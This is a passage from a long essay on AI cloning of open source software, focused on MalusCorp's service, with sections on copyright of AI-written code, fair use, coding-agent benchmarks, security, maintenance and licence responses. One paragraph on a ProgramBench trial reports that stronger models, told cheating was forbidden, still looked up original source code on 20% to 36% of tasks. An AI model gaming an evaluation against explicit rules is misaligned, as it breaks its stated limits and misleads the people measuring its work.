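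The analogy is imperfect because headnotes are prose and a program is mostly functional. Ross also did not dispute on appeal that LegalEase had copied the headnotes, and the judges decided only whether they were original enough for copyright and whether using them was fair. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases soon.

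The ruling may also change. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the rule on ideas that have merged with their expression. In November Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

The Third Circuit also issued the 1986 decision whose broad approach to program structure Judge Walker rejected in *Altai*. Montgomery-Reeves quotes that decision, but only for a general point about applying old principles to new technology. A maintainer who sued in the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, could try to revive the 1986 approach, under which a detailed specification would be much more likely to contain protected structure.

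People who defend cloning can answer that detail in a specification is harmless if it describes only what the software does. A specification might list a thousand odd behaviours without revealing how the code produces them. The European decision on SAS supports this reply, because World Programming was trying to match its rival's output. But the reply is weaker for faker, whose output includes names that somebody selected. Leaving out the lists of names would make MalusCorp's clone less faithful, but copying them would be legally riskier.

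### A process built to escape a licence

A maintainer can win an ordinary infringement case without proving bad intent, because a company that copies protected code by accident still infringes. Wanting to escape a licence is not infringement unless the company also copies protected code. Motive can still affect how a court reads ambiguous evidence, whether it accepts a fair use defence and how much money it awards.

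Readers of Corbet's article argued about this in the case of chardet. One thought the outcome might depend on whether the prompts showed an obvious attempt to remove the copyright or a good-faith attempt to make something new. Another said Blanchard might fail that test because his only motive was to avoid the licence. Someone else replied that the new version was much faster and more accurate. That would be harder for a Malus customer to argue, since the clone is supposed to do exactly what the original did.

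If the clone did contain protected expression, the customer might need to claim fair use. The judges rejected that defence in the Ross case partly because Ross had used Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw. A clone also replaces its original. Harm to the maintainer's market would be easiest to show when the maintainer sells commercial licences to companies that will not accept the AGPL, because the maintainer could lose a sale with each clone.

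Intent also affects damages. If the owner registered the work in time, an American court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, five times the usual maximum. A customer who ordered clones only of AGPL packages would struggle to present any copying as an innocent mistake. So would a developer whose records showed that they kept rewriting the code until its similarity score was low enough, because that would look like an effort to disguise copying.

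In March 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* made intent more important for companies that provide services to others. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) explains that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if its conduct was conscious and culpable. That should help a company that rents out a general-purpose AI model. It would help Malus less, because Malus writes the clones itself and could face a claim for its own copying. A maintainer's lawyer could also show a jury the link to "Emergency AGPL Removal" as evidence of intent.

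Still, people who build a clean room nearly always want to avoid needing permission. Columbia and Compaq did, and took precautions so they could proceed lawfully. A court could likewise see a well-run AI process as evidence of care. The argument from intent is therefore weak on its own, and is most useful when a maintainer has already found a suspicious resemblance.

### What would settle the question

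As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an AI rewrite of a program. Corbet thought any rulings would probably conflict. A lawsuit over chardet might not settle much about whether exposure to the original code in training matters, because Claude also read several of the old files during the rewrite. The most informative case would involve a large package cloned only from its documentation, with complete records of what each agent received. Judges could then ask whether the clone contained protected expression that could only have come from the model's training.

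An experiment could provide some of the same information without a lawsuit. Every model's training data ends at a cutoff date. A researcher could choose a hundred packages published before a model's cutoff and a hundred published after it, matched by language, size and purpose. The same agents would clone all two hundred from specifications, without internet access. The researcher would compare each clone with its original, ideally ignoring similarities that the package's function makes unavoidable.

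If clones of older packages were no closer to their originals than clones of newer ones, memory would probably be contributing little. If they were clearly closer, that would support the critics. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Meeus and colleagues came close by testing paired models, but those models completed single functions rather than cloning whole packages from specifications. MalusCorp does not disclose its models, so a researcher would do better to use the free imitation of Malus with a model whose training cutoff is public.

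Matching the packages would be difficult. Many packages published in 2026 contain AI-written code, and a similar model might write code like it without having seen it, which could hide the effect of memory. New packages also borrow from old ones. The researcher could allow for this by repeating the experiment with an older model whose training cutoff came before any of the two hundred packages was published. That model could not have memorised the packages, so the researcher could subtract any difference between the two groups in its clones from the main result.

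## What a buyer of a clone gets

Even if every court accepted that a clone is a new and lawful work, a Malus customer could still get a bad deal, because the customer may not own the code and nobody else uses, tests or repairs it.

### Who owns the code

MalusCorp promises its customers outright ownership, which American law probably does not allow for AI-written code. In the leading case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", an image made by the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built. He named the machine as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the author of a work must be a human being. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship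 claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026).

Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains that Thaler gave up the argument that he was the author himself by naming the machine as author. The judges therefore did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case set no precedent, so Knobbe Martens goes too far in saying that it in effect applies the ruling nationwide. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the justices can still take up the question in a later case.

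A January 2025 Copyright Office report covers the more common situation, in which a person tells an AI what to make. The Office's announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), says that copyright can protect the output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". Prompts alone do not give the user enough control for that with current technology, according to a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). The Office tested a prompt for a picture of a cat, and the AI filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression by itself and added a human hand that the user had not requested, according to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author.

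A Malus customer contributes even less than the person who asked for the cat. The customer only uploads a list of package names, so it is hard to see which expressive element of the clone they could claim to have determined.

The TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office* quotes the report's example of a film with AI-generated special effects, which copyright protects as a film even if it does not protect the effects separately. By the same reasoning, the payroll company would keep the copyright in the program its employees wrote, even with an unprotected date package inside it. If its programmers later rewrote much of the clone, the company could own the copyright in the parts they had changed, but not in the rest.

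Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, points out that the decisions people usually cite to show that AI output has no copyright are all American, and that the software industry can hardly accept this reading of them. Google has reported that AI generates 75% of its new code. If none of that code had copyright, much of the code in one of the world's most profitable industries would be in the public domain. Guadamuz suggests that existing law may already offer a way to avoid this. That seems plausible for code that engineers planned, reviewed and edited, but it wouldn't help a Malus customer, whose engineers did none of those things.

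European law seems to lead to a similar result. The Free Software Foundation Europe is a charity separate from the American foundation behind the GPL. Its August 2026 review, *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code*, cites a 2024 survey in which EU member states acknowledged that copyright cannot cover work generated entirely by AI. The review treats the UK and Ireland as outliers. Under a 1988 British statute, when a computer generates a work with no human author, the law treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it as the author. For a Malus clone, that could well be MalusCorp, in which case a British customer would need the MalusCorp-0 licence.

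### What the missing copyright costs

As FSFE explains, nobody can attach licence terms to software in the public domain. The payroll company could therefore use its clone, sell it and keep the source code secret, but if a rival obtained the code, the company could not use copyright to stop them from copying it. A rival can easily obtain the code when a program runs in a browser, because the website sends the JavaScript to every visitor.

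Code that stays on a company's own servers is easier to protect. According to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*, companies that rely on AI-written code are turning to trade secrets, recording what their engineers contributed and keeping people involved in the most valuable projects. A clone is a poor candidate for a trade secret, though. A trade secret must be valuable because others don't know it, and a rival who wants the same functions can download the original package for free.

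Most customers would lose little from this. The payroll company doesn't want to sell date packages, and it could keep using its clone even if a rival copied it. The loss is more serious for a company that clones an entire AGPL product to sell it, since a competitor could copy the clone instead of making its own. It could also be a problem for a start-up that hopes to be acquired. Guadamuz notes that mergers and valuations depend on software copyright, so an acquirer's lawyers will probably ask which parts of the code the start-up owns.

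Patents also remain a risk, as Plagiarism Today warns, and cloning can increase it. Apache 2.0 and version 3 of the GPL, LGPL and AGPL include permission to use the contributors' patents, but only in the licensed program and, on varying terms, in versions based on it. A company that replaced an Apache package with an independent clone would no longer have to give credit, but it would also lose that permission. The loss hardly matters for left-pad, but it could matter a great deal for video compression, where large companies hold many patents and also contribute code.

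### What passing a test proves

A test gives a program some input and checks the answer. The clone of is-number passed all of the original's tests, but a clone of a larger package can do that and still be wrong.

Suppose the payroll company's date package has a function that adds days to a date. The original advances the calendar date, while the clone adds 24 hours for each day. The tests run on a server set to universal time, where every day has 24 hours, so both versions give the same answers. In New York, the day the clocks go back in autumn has 25 hours. If the clone adds one day to midnight on that date, it returns 11 p.m. on the same date. A night shift could end up in the wrong pay period, perhaps months after the company installed the clone.

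Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProgramBench* that a program that passes its tests may still differ from the original on inputs nobody tried. They also found that the tests of 100 open source projects ran an average of 56.8% of the projects' lines of code. A clone could therefore pass all of a typical project's tests even though more than 40% of the original's code was never run. Running a line once also doesn't show that it works for every input. For example, the original addition function would have run in full on the server set to universal time.

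Small doubts about single packages add up quickly across an order of 50. If each clone has a 98% chance of matching its original in every case that matters to the customer, and the chances are independent, the probability that all 50 match is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36,

or about 36%. On average, one clone in the order would be wrong, and the customer wouldn't know which. With 300 dependencies the probability falls to about 0.2%. To have a 90% chance that all 50 match, the customer would need each clone to be about 99.8% reliable.

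The 98% is an assumption, and the chances are unlikely to be fully independent. If one model writes all the clones, the same time zone error could appear in several of them. For the same average reliability, shared errors make a perfect order more likely, but a bad order may contain several faults. The customer can improve the odds by testing the clones inside its own program, especially if it uses only three of lodash's several hundred functions. Keeping the originals also carries risk, because an ordinary update can change how a package behaves, as a chardet update did when it renamed some encodings. But a company can usually reverse a bad update in minutes, and thousands of other users may have found the problem first.

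### How well agents rebuild programs

Several research groups measured how well AI can recreate software in 2026, though mostly on complete programs rather than packages like those Malus sells. In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues gave agents 200 compiled programs and their documentation, but not the source code, and asked them to write replacements. None of the nine models they tried in May passed all the tests for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

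The same model did far better on a benchmark with a much larger budget. In *MirrorCode*, which the research group Epoch AI developed with the evaluator METR, agents also have to rebuild programs without seeing the source code. They can run the original as often as they like, read its documentation and check their work against about two thirds of the tests. Epoch AI hides the rest and counts a program as solved only if its output matches the original's exactly on every test. Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, although every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

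One of the rebuilt programs was gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 finished in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. The result is impressive, but a customer would probably miss a fault like this.

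The two benchmarks use different programs and tests, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task, and the budget probably explains part of the gap in scores. That is bad for Malus customers, because the company's prices don't cover a large budget. If gotree's lines average 35 characters, its code comes to about 560 kilobytes, for which Malus would charge $5.60 at a cent per kilobyte. MalusCorp would lose money if it spent $251 on that order. Newer models are stronger and often cheaper, so the gap between Malus's prices and the cost of careful work is probably shrinking, but Epoch AI still describes MirrorCode as not fully solved.

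MalusCorp's agents may also have less information than the agents in both benchmarks, which could run the original program to see how it handled odd inputs. MalusCorp's agents cannot do that if, as the company says, they read only documentation. Memory may also have helped the benchmark agents, since the originals are open source and the models had probably seen them in training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they seemed to remember, so it doubts that memory explains most of the results.

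In a further trial, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them that cheating was forbidden. A panel of AI judges still flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. These figures are rough because the judges often disagreed, but they suggest that when a clone matches its original unusually well, the reason may be that an agent found the code online. A customer who sees only the finished product would have trouble telling whether this had happened.

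Agents do worse when they have to learn what a program does from its screen. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five leading systems use real websites and Android apps as a person would, then rebuild them. The best system fully reproduced 22.9% of the required functions. Malus's task is easier in one respect, because a package's documentation lists its functions, whereas the agents in this study had to discover each feature by clicking.

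In the study closest to Malus's product, *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents design and write 15 packages from specifications, then had other agents write programs with them. The second group often wrote extra code, mainly because the packages were rigid or awkward to use. Functions were seldom missing. A Malus clone avoids much of this problem because it keeps the original's interface, which a person designed. The code inside the clone could still be awkward, and the customer's programmers would notice the first time they had to change it.

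### The security argument for cloning

On stage, Nolan promoted Malus largely as a way to avoid the danger of running strangers' code. His examples were Log4Shell and packages that their own authors had sabotaged. The Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through npm in September 2025, is a stronger example. It stole maintainers' access keys, which it found by running TruffleHog, Ayrey's own program, on its victims' computers. It then used the keys to publish infected versions of the maintainers' packages, which infected other maintainers. A clone that needs no other npm packages would have been immune, because it never receives updates from npm.

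A plain copy of the original would also have been immune, because the worm and the sabotage both reached companies through new releases. A company that had fixed the version number of each dependency and stored its own copies was safe until it chose to update, and it could wait a few weeks to see whether anyone reported a problem. Open source licences allow this and it costs almost nothing, so for this kind of attack a clone adds only freedom from the licence.

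Log4Shell was a different kind of problem, and cloning might not have prevented it. The flaw was in a feature that Log4j had had since 2013, not in something slipped into a new release. The feature replaced certain expressions in a text with information from elsewhere, including from other computers. This was documented behaviour, so an agent that worked faithfully from the documentation could have reproduced the feature and its flaw. When the news broke in December 2021, companies searched their systems for Log4j and installed the repaired version. The owner of a clone would not have found it by searching for that name, and would have had no repaired version to install.

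The clean CVE record that Nolan promised can also mislead a company for as long as it uses the clone. Dependency checkers mostly compare each package's name and version with a list of known flaws, so they will report no problems with a private clone, however many flaws it has. A popular package with a dozen old CVEs may look worse, but each CVE records a flaw that somebody found and, in most cases, fixed.

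A clone can lose fixes that the original's documentation doesn't describe. For example, one Lodash function fills in missing settings by merging one nested collection of values into another. In 2019 researchers reported that an attacker could use crafted input to make this function alter the template that nearly all JavaScript objects share, and so change how the rest of the program behaves. The maintainers added a check. The documentation describes the merging, and an agent that implemented only that description could bring the flaw back. A good model may know about the danger, and Malus's scan for common vulnerabilities might catch it because it is well known. Less well-known fixes exist only as a few odd-looking lines in the original code.

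One security advantage of a clone is that attackers have much less reason to look for mistakes in its code. An attacker who finds a mistake in lodash's code can use it against thousands of companies, while a mistake that exists only in one company's clone can be used only against that company. This protects small companies better than banks, which attackers are willing to study one at a time. It doesn't protect against flaws like Log4Shell that come from the behaviour the clone is supposed to copy.

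### A snapshot nobody maintains

Mike McQuaid, who develops Homebrew, a popular tool for installing open source software, told 404 Media that the customer gets "a snapshot with none of the maintenance". He regards open source as a continuing relationship that includes security patches, bug fixes, changes for new platforms and what maintainers have learned from years of user reports. He compares a clone to a fork (a separately developed copy of a project) in which nobody understands the code or knows what to do when it breaks. He calls the result technical debt, programmers' term for work that a shortcut postpones.

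How much this matters depends on the package. Left-pad does one small thing that will never change, so a snapshot of it could last for decades. A date package needs attention every year because governments keep changing their time zones and daylight saving dates. If the payroll company's clone includes its own table of those rules, it will give wrong answers once a country where the company has customers changes them. McQuaid also assumes that somebody maintains the original. Many packages have had no active maintainer for years, so a company that depends on one of them already has a snapshot.

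Malus's prices are low enough that the customer could order a new clone whenever the original changed. But a new clone may change every line, whereas a normal update changes only a few. The customer would lose all the confidence it had gained from a year of using the old clone, and would have to repeat its testing for the sake of one repair.

### Whether AI can do the upkeep

McQuaid's objection depends on maintenance needing people, but AI has made at least part of that work very cheap. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open source Python projects, Claude Opus 5 fixed 97% at an average cost of $1.29 and in under ten minutes each, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). These bugs have been public for years, which may have inflated the score. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) found similar results on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites. Claude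 Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts for a total of $75, about half its predecessor's cost.

At $1.29 a repair, a company with 50 clones that each needed one repair a month would pay $774 a year. That is less than many companies spend on one programmer in a week. If writing the fixes were the only obstacle to maintaining a clone, McQuaid's objection would be much weaker.

But every task in those benchmarks begins with a person's description of the problem. Some of Lodash's millions of users report its faults, while a private clone is used only by the company that bought it, which will usually discover a fault when it causes a problem. The company could have an agent search the clone for mistakes. The agent would find some, but if it hasn't been told about New York payrolls, it may not test the night when the clocks change.

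The company could also have an agent watch the original project and make the same repairs to the clone. But if the original is under the AGPL and the agent copies a patch from it, the clone will contain the kind of code the company paid to avoid. A public security notice is safer to work from, because it normally describes the flaw without including the code that fixes it. Ordinary bug fixes often come with no such description, so somebody would have to write a small specification for each one and give it to an agent that hadn't seen the patch. The company would still depend on the original's maintainers to find the problems.

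Agents are also less reliable when a task requires judgement about a program's future. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark based on what open source maintainers would accept into their projects, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%. A solution that broke an essential requirement scored zero. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, says models still struggle to anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes. The way clones are structured may make this harder. In ProgramBench, the more successful replacements typically had 3 files, compared with 15 in the originals, and their functions were fewer and longer. A person would find such code tiring to work on, though it may be less of a problem for an agent.

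A company with one small AGPL package, good tests of its own and a programmer willing to read the clone could do reasonably well with Malus. It would understand what it had bought and could repair it with an agent's help. It could also skip Malus and run the agents itself, with a budget large enough to do the work properly. A company that uploaded several hundred dependencies, most of them under the MIT licence, would have to maintain all the clones itself, and would avoid little more than the requirement to include a page of copyright notices.

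## What cheap cloning does to open source, and what could be done

A disappointing clone mostly harms the company that bought it. Maintainers have more to worry about if clones become good and cheap enough for thousands of companies to use. People have long been free to write a new program that does the same job as an open source one, but it used to take skilled programmers months, so few did it just to escape a licence. Some critics accept that AI clones are lawful but think the law gave fair results only because cloning was expensive.

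### Whether the law gives weight to labour

Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge takes a similar position. She told 404 Media that much of the law "was designed with human scale inefficiencies in mind", and that the labour in a clean room was "part of the calculus" when courts accepted the method.

The main decisions give little support for treating labour as part of the rule. Justice Bradley did not rely on Baker's effort in his reasoning, and Judge Walker held in *Altai* that hard work does not earn copyright. If an owner's labour doesn't count, it would be strange to hold a rival's lack of labour against the rival.

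The cost of cloning can matter when a defendant who copied protected expression claims fair use. Since 1994 the Supreme Court has told judges to consider what would happen to the original's market if many people did what the defendant did. When a clone took months to write, a judge could assume that few people would make one. A maintainer suing over a Malus clone could argue that many people might, because anyone with a credit card can order one.

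Congress has passed a law that takes a rival's labour into account for computer chips, but nothing similar for programs. In the early 1980s a company could photograph the layers of a rival's chip and reproduce the layout for a small fraction of the design cost, and copyright did not clearly cover chip layouts. In 1984 Congress created a separate ten-year right in them. Rivals may still study a protected chip and use what they learn in a layout of their own. The bill's sponsors explained that even a fairly similar layout would be lawful if the rival had put significant toil and investment into it.

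Rose's point works better as an explanation of why people tolerated the rule. Suppose a developer releases a date package under the AGPL and also sells commercial licences, at $20,000 a year, to companies that won't accept the AGPL. If a replacement would take $300,000 of programmers' time, the payroll company could buy 15 years of licences for the same money. If agents can produce one for $5,000, including somebody's time to check it, the company recovers the cost in three months. These figures are invented, but a developer generally can't charge much more for a licence than it costs to do without one, and so could lose this income even if the law doesn't change.

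The same reasoning applies to copyleft authors who sell nothing. Ronacher (2026) writes in *AI And The Ship of Theseus* that copyleft depends heavily on copyright and "friction", and that people can now trivially rewrite published code. Armin Ronacher created Flask, a popular Python toolkit for building websites. He had wanted chardet to have a different licence for years, and he tells readers to consider him very biased.

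### Moral right or economic tool

Ayrey asked his FOSDEM audience whether copyright in open source is a moral right or an economic tool. The two views can lead to opposite verdicts on the same clone.

On the economic view, a clone is bad only if it has bad effects. The chardet rewrite does well by this standard, since everyone got a faster program and the old version is still available under the LGPL. A private clone of a tiny MIT package makes almost no difference. Cloning an AGPL package is harmful if its author lives on commercial licences and has to stop work as a result. That also hurts companies that would gladly have kept paying.

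On the moral view, whether cloning is wrong depends on how far the author's claim extends, which is hard to say. French law gives authors a lasting right to have their name on their work and to object to distortions of it. That right doesn't cover a program that somebody else wrote to do the same job. If authors had a broader claim, over what a program does, then Phoenix's engineers and the volunteers who wrote free replacements for Unix, a commercial operating system, would also have done wrong. For chardet, it's also unclear who would hold the claim, because Pilgrim translated Mozilla's program and Blanchard then maintained the translation for more than twelve years.

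Neither option describes the main purpose of copyleft, which is to protect a program's users. *Is legal the same as legitimate* (Hong, 2026) starts from that purpose in its reply to Ronacher and to Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database. Sanfilippo had defended AI rewrites by noting that the GNU project, which produced the GPL, lawfully rewrote Unix's tools. Hong accepts the legal argument but thinks the comparison works against Sanfilippo, because GNU replaced closed software with free software, while the chardet rewrite took away a guarantee that users already had.

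Ronacher believes that society is better off when people share, and that the GPL works against this by restricting what they can do with code. Hong replies that the GPL lets people change a program privately and attaches a condition only when they pass it on. They disagree because Ronacher is thinking of the next programmer, who has more freedom under the MIT license, while Hong is thinking of everyone who later receives that programmer's version.

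The Free Software Foundation agrees with Hong. Hong quotes its executive director, Zoë Kooyman, as saying that refusing others the rights one received as a user is "highly antisocial, no matter what method you use". According to AI Productivity, a technology site, she also cautioned against calling an AI rewrite "clean".

Hong's argument is stronger against Malus than against chardet. Anyone can still read, change and share chardet 7, and users have lost only the assurance that other people's versions will stay open. A Malus clone need not give the public anything, because the buyer can keep it secret. An open source clone of a closed commercial program would easily pass Hong's test.

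### Whether open source was already failing its maintainers

Nolan thinks maintainers were losing long before AI could clone their work. Developers often tell him that open source has won because 80% or 90% of applications rely on it, but he told 404 Media that those applications rely on "the wholesale exploitation of massive communities of workers". A company's chief technology officer can change strategy and abandon a library, leaving the people who worked on it stranded. He also rejects the idea that an open source licence makes a developer ethical, since the code can end up in weapons.

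On stage, Nolan's salesman character described the imbalance from the maintainers' side. Google had used AI to find a batch of flaws in FFmpeg, a video-processing package, and volunteers had to deal with them. By his account, one flaw affected only a format from a single decades-old video game, but people harassed the maintainers until they fixed it. He also mentioned that some companies make contributors sign agreements that transfer enough rights for the company to relicense the contributors' work later without using AI.

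The history of chardet supports much of this. Its copyleft licence, the LGPL, had kept the code open but had not brought in enough help or money. Despite the package's huge number of users, Blanchard maintained it alone in his spare time. ShiftMag argues that the people most outraged by the change of licence had benefited from his work for a decade without helping him.

But this doesn't show that cloning would make things better. A copyleft licence is one of the few things that can force a company to negotiate with a maintainer, and cheap clones would weaken it. Nolan has not said what should replace the licences.

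Others fear that people will stop contributing. Wisniewski, who learned to program as a child by typing in programs from magazines, now feels "every incentive to not share my work" (*AI and the Destruction of the Creative Commons*, 2026). Cloning is not the only reason, as Wisniewski also fears that AI will help attackers find weaknesses in published code. Hong worries about trust. People contributed to chardet on the understanding that anyone who built on it would share under the same terms, and Hong thinks this made contributing rational.

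How contributors react will probably depend on why they write open source code. A programmer who publishes to build a reputation still has their name on the original, and loses only the users who switch to a clone. A volunteer who chose the GPL so that nobody could release a closed source version has more reason to stop. Many contributors work for companies that need the package, and those companies have little reason to take their employees off it unless cloning it becomes cheaper than sharing the upkeep.

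Nobody appears to have measured any effect of AI cloning on open source contributions. The effect would be difficult to isolate because AI was also changing how people wrote and submitted code in 2026. A researcher could compare copyleft packages with permissive ones of similar size and popularity. If cloning discourages contributors, contributions to the copyleft packages should have fallen more since March, because their authors had more to lose.

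Blanchard doubts that licences were ever much of a barrier. He told 404 Media that "the main obstacles were time and money", and gave as examples Linux, the IBM BIOS and Wine, a program that runs Windows software on other systems. The examples support his point, because all three involve people rebuilding commercial products, whose licences were far stricter than the LGPL. But a company that faced months of rewriting often chose to comply with the GPL instead, and it may choose differently when the rewrite takes five days. Blanchard doesn't welcome the danger to the business of selling software, but he sees no way to reverse it.

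### A project that moved to copyleft

At least one project has changed its licence partly because of AI rewriting. The developers of Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to run on Macs with Apple's own chips, had used the MIT licence for most of their code so that other free operating systems could borrow it. In November 2026 they announced that they were moving all their repositories to the GPL, according to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026).

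*Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), a Russian news report, explains why the Asahi Linux project is changing its license from MIT to GPL. Makers of commercial clones had copied unfinished code from the developers' personal repositories. They had also published work based on Asahi's without credit, or used AI tools to rewrite the code and hide where it came from.

The report says the MIT licence allows this. That is only partly right, because publishing a copy without credit already broke the licence. Under the GPL, clone makers who copy Asahi's new code will also have to share their changes. But the GPL won't stop an independent rewrite, and the clone makers can keep using the code they received under MIT.

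Asahi's decision is weak evidence of a wider trend. Wine changed from a permissive licence to the LGPL in 2002 to discourage closed versions, so projects were making this choice long before AI. But Asahi's decision does show that cheap rewriting can push developers towards copyleft as well as away from it.

### Which way the code moves

Ronacher named his essay after the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship once its owners have replaced every plank. He thinks a program rewritten from scratch is plainly a new program, even if it keeps the old name. He is more interested in where AI rewriting will lead, and asks whether copyleft programs will reappear under permissive licences, closed programs as open source, or open source programs as closed ones.

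There are already examples of the first. Besides chardet and MongoDB's disputed detection rules, Ronacher has started rewriting readline, which handles text typed at a command line, because of its GPL licence. Vercel, a web hosting company, used AI to rebuild Bash, the GNU project's command-line program. Ronacher says Vercel then "got visibly upset" when someone did the same to Next.js, its own toolkit for building websites. Hong says it was Cloudflare, a competitor, and points out that Next.js carries the MIT licence, so Cloudflare had not violated it. Vercel's reaction suggests that companies can dislike being cloned even when they have released their code under a permissive licence.

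Developers can also use AI to imitate commercial software. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a set of free programs that imitate seven of Adobe's creative applications. The developer, Brandon Thomas, reportedly made them with help from Claude Opus 5.5. According to ArtCraft's website, they are clean-room reimplementations, built from public specifications and from observing how Adobe's programs behave. The image editor, for example, uses Adobe's published description of the Photoshop file format. Guadamuz notes that nobody outside the project knows how much of the code Claude wrote or how closely Thomas directed it.

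A rewrite of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a much weaker claim to be a clean room. According to an account quoted in 12 Grams of Carbon's *Open source maintainers need an answer to AI clean rooms*, a developer who had posted a copy of the program's leaked source code feared a lawsuit, so he had OpenAI's Codex rewrite about 512,000 lines of TypeScript in Python overnight. The account says this preserved the program's behaviour "without copying a single original line". But the developer had the original code, so this is much like Corbet's example of translating chardet into Lisp.

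In *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering* (2026), Denver Gingerich of the Software Freedom Conservancy reports a benefit for people who own locked devices. Developers used AI to work out what kind of update file a Zyxel network switch would accept. Owners can now replace its closed software with OpenWrt, a free system, in a couple of minutes instead of having to modify the hardware. People wrote and reviewed OpenWrt over many years. Gingerich is less comfortable with projects that fill such devices with AI-written code that hardly anyone has read, and agrees with 404 Media's Jason Koebler that this will lead to hacked devices.

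These examples show why some supporters of free software welcome cloning. eordano (2026), in *AI Clones and the Explosion of Libre Software*, expects it to produce much more free software. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) goes further and sees the end of copyright for all software, which is an exaggeration because copying Photoshop's actual code would still infringe. But copyright in that code will be worth much less if anyone can lawfully replace the program in a few weeks.

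Open source is easier to clone than commercial software because its code, tests and documentation are public, whereas someone cloning Photoshop can see only what the program does. A commercial company can also keep important parts of its product on its own servers. But one good free replacement for a commercial program can serve everybody, while each private clone from Malus serves a single customer. So even if clones of open source packages greatly outnumber free clones of commercial programs, the public could still gain overall.

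Commercial companies can also afford to sue. Willison expects well-funded lawsuits once these companies see AI threatening their closed code. Ronacher expects few disputes to reach court, because everyone involved will be afraid of setting a precedent. If a company such as Adobe did sue over a clone and won, maintainers could use the ruling against people who clone their packages.

### New licences, hidden tests and other legal tools

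Hong proposes a "specification copyleft" that would cover a project's specification and tests. Hong argues that the specification contains the essential intellectual content of a project, since an agent can now generate code from it. Copyright protects the wording of a specification and the code of a test, so anyone who published copies of them with a clone would have to follow their licence. But it does not protect the behaviour they describe. Someone could read them, or run the original, and write a new description in their own words, as Baker did with Selden's essay.

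*The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licence that extends copyleft from code to the AI models trained on it. The paper argues that this would give developers more control and encourage open source AI. The licence would bind a company only if training required the author's permission, which courts are still deciding. To enforce it, the author would also have to find out that the company had used the code. Because the licence is aimed at models, it would do little about clones made with them.

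An author could instead write a licence that forbids AI cloning. This would face the same obstacle, because a clone that contains none of the author's expression needs no licence. The program would also stop being open source in the usual sense, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, rejects licences that ban particular uses. The Initiative does not appear to have taken a public position on AI rewrites.

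Bruce Perens, who wrote the original version of that definition, believes AI has destroyed the economics of software development. *AI can rewrite open source code* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I'm breaking the glass and pulling the fire alarm!" The same article quotes Sanfilippo's advice to "build a new mental model and adapt" instead of fighting each rewrite.

Maintainers could make cloning harder by publishing their code but not their tests. The developers of SQLite, a database found in nearly every smartphone, have long kept one of their most thorough test suites private. Tests are very useful to an agent. When Ronacher had an AI translate one of his own libraries into another language, the AI worked from the tests. But volunteers also need tests to check that their changes haven't broken anything, and an agent that can run the original can make its own tests by trying thousands of inputs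 and recording the outputs.

A contract could forbid cloning even where copyright doesn't. A company could supply its program only to customers who promise not to imitate it. This doesn't suit open source, because anyone who receives a copy can pass it on to people who have promised nothing, and the GPL forbids adding such a condition. In Europe, under the SAS judgment, a software owner also can't use a licence to stop customers from studying how a program behaves.

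Maintainers could also seek patents, which cover even a clone written independently. But few packages do anything new enough to patent. An application costs thousands of dollars, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2014, American courts have rejected many software patents as too abstract. The Free Software Foundation has campaigned against software patents for decades because they threaten people who write free programs independently.

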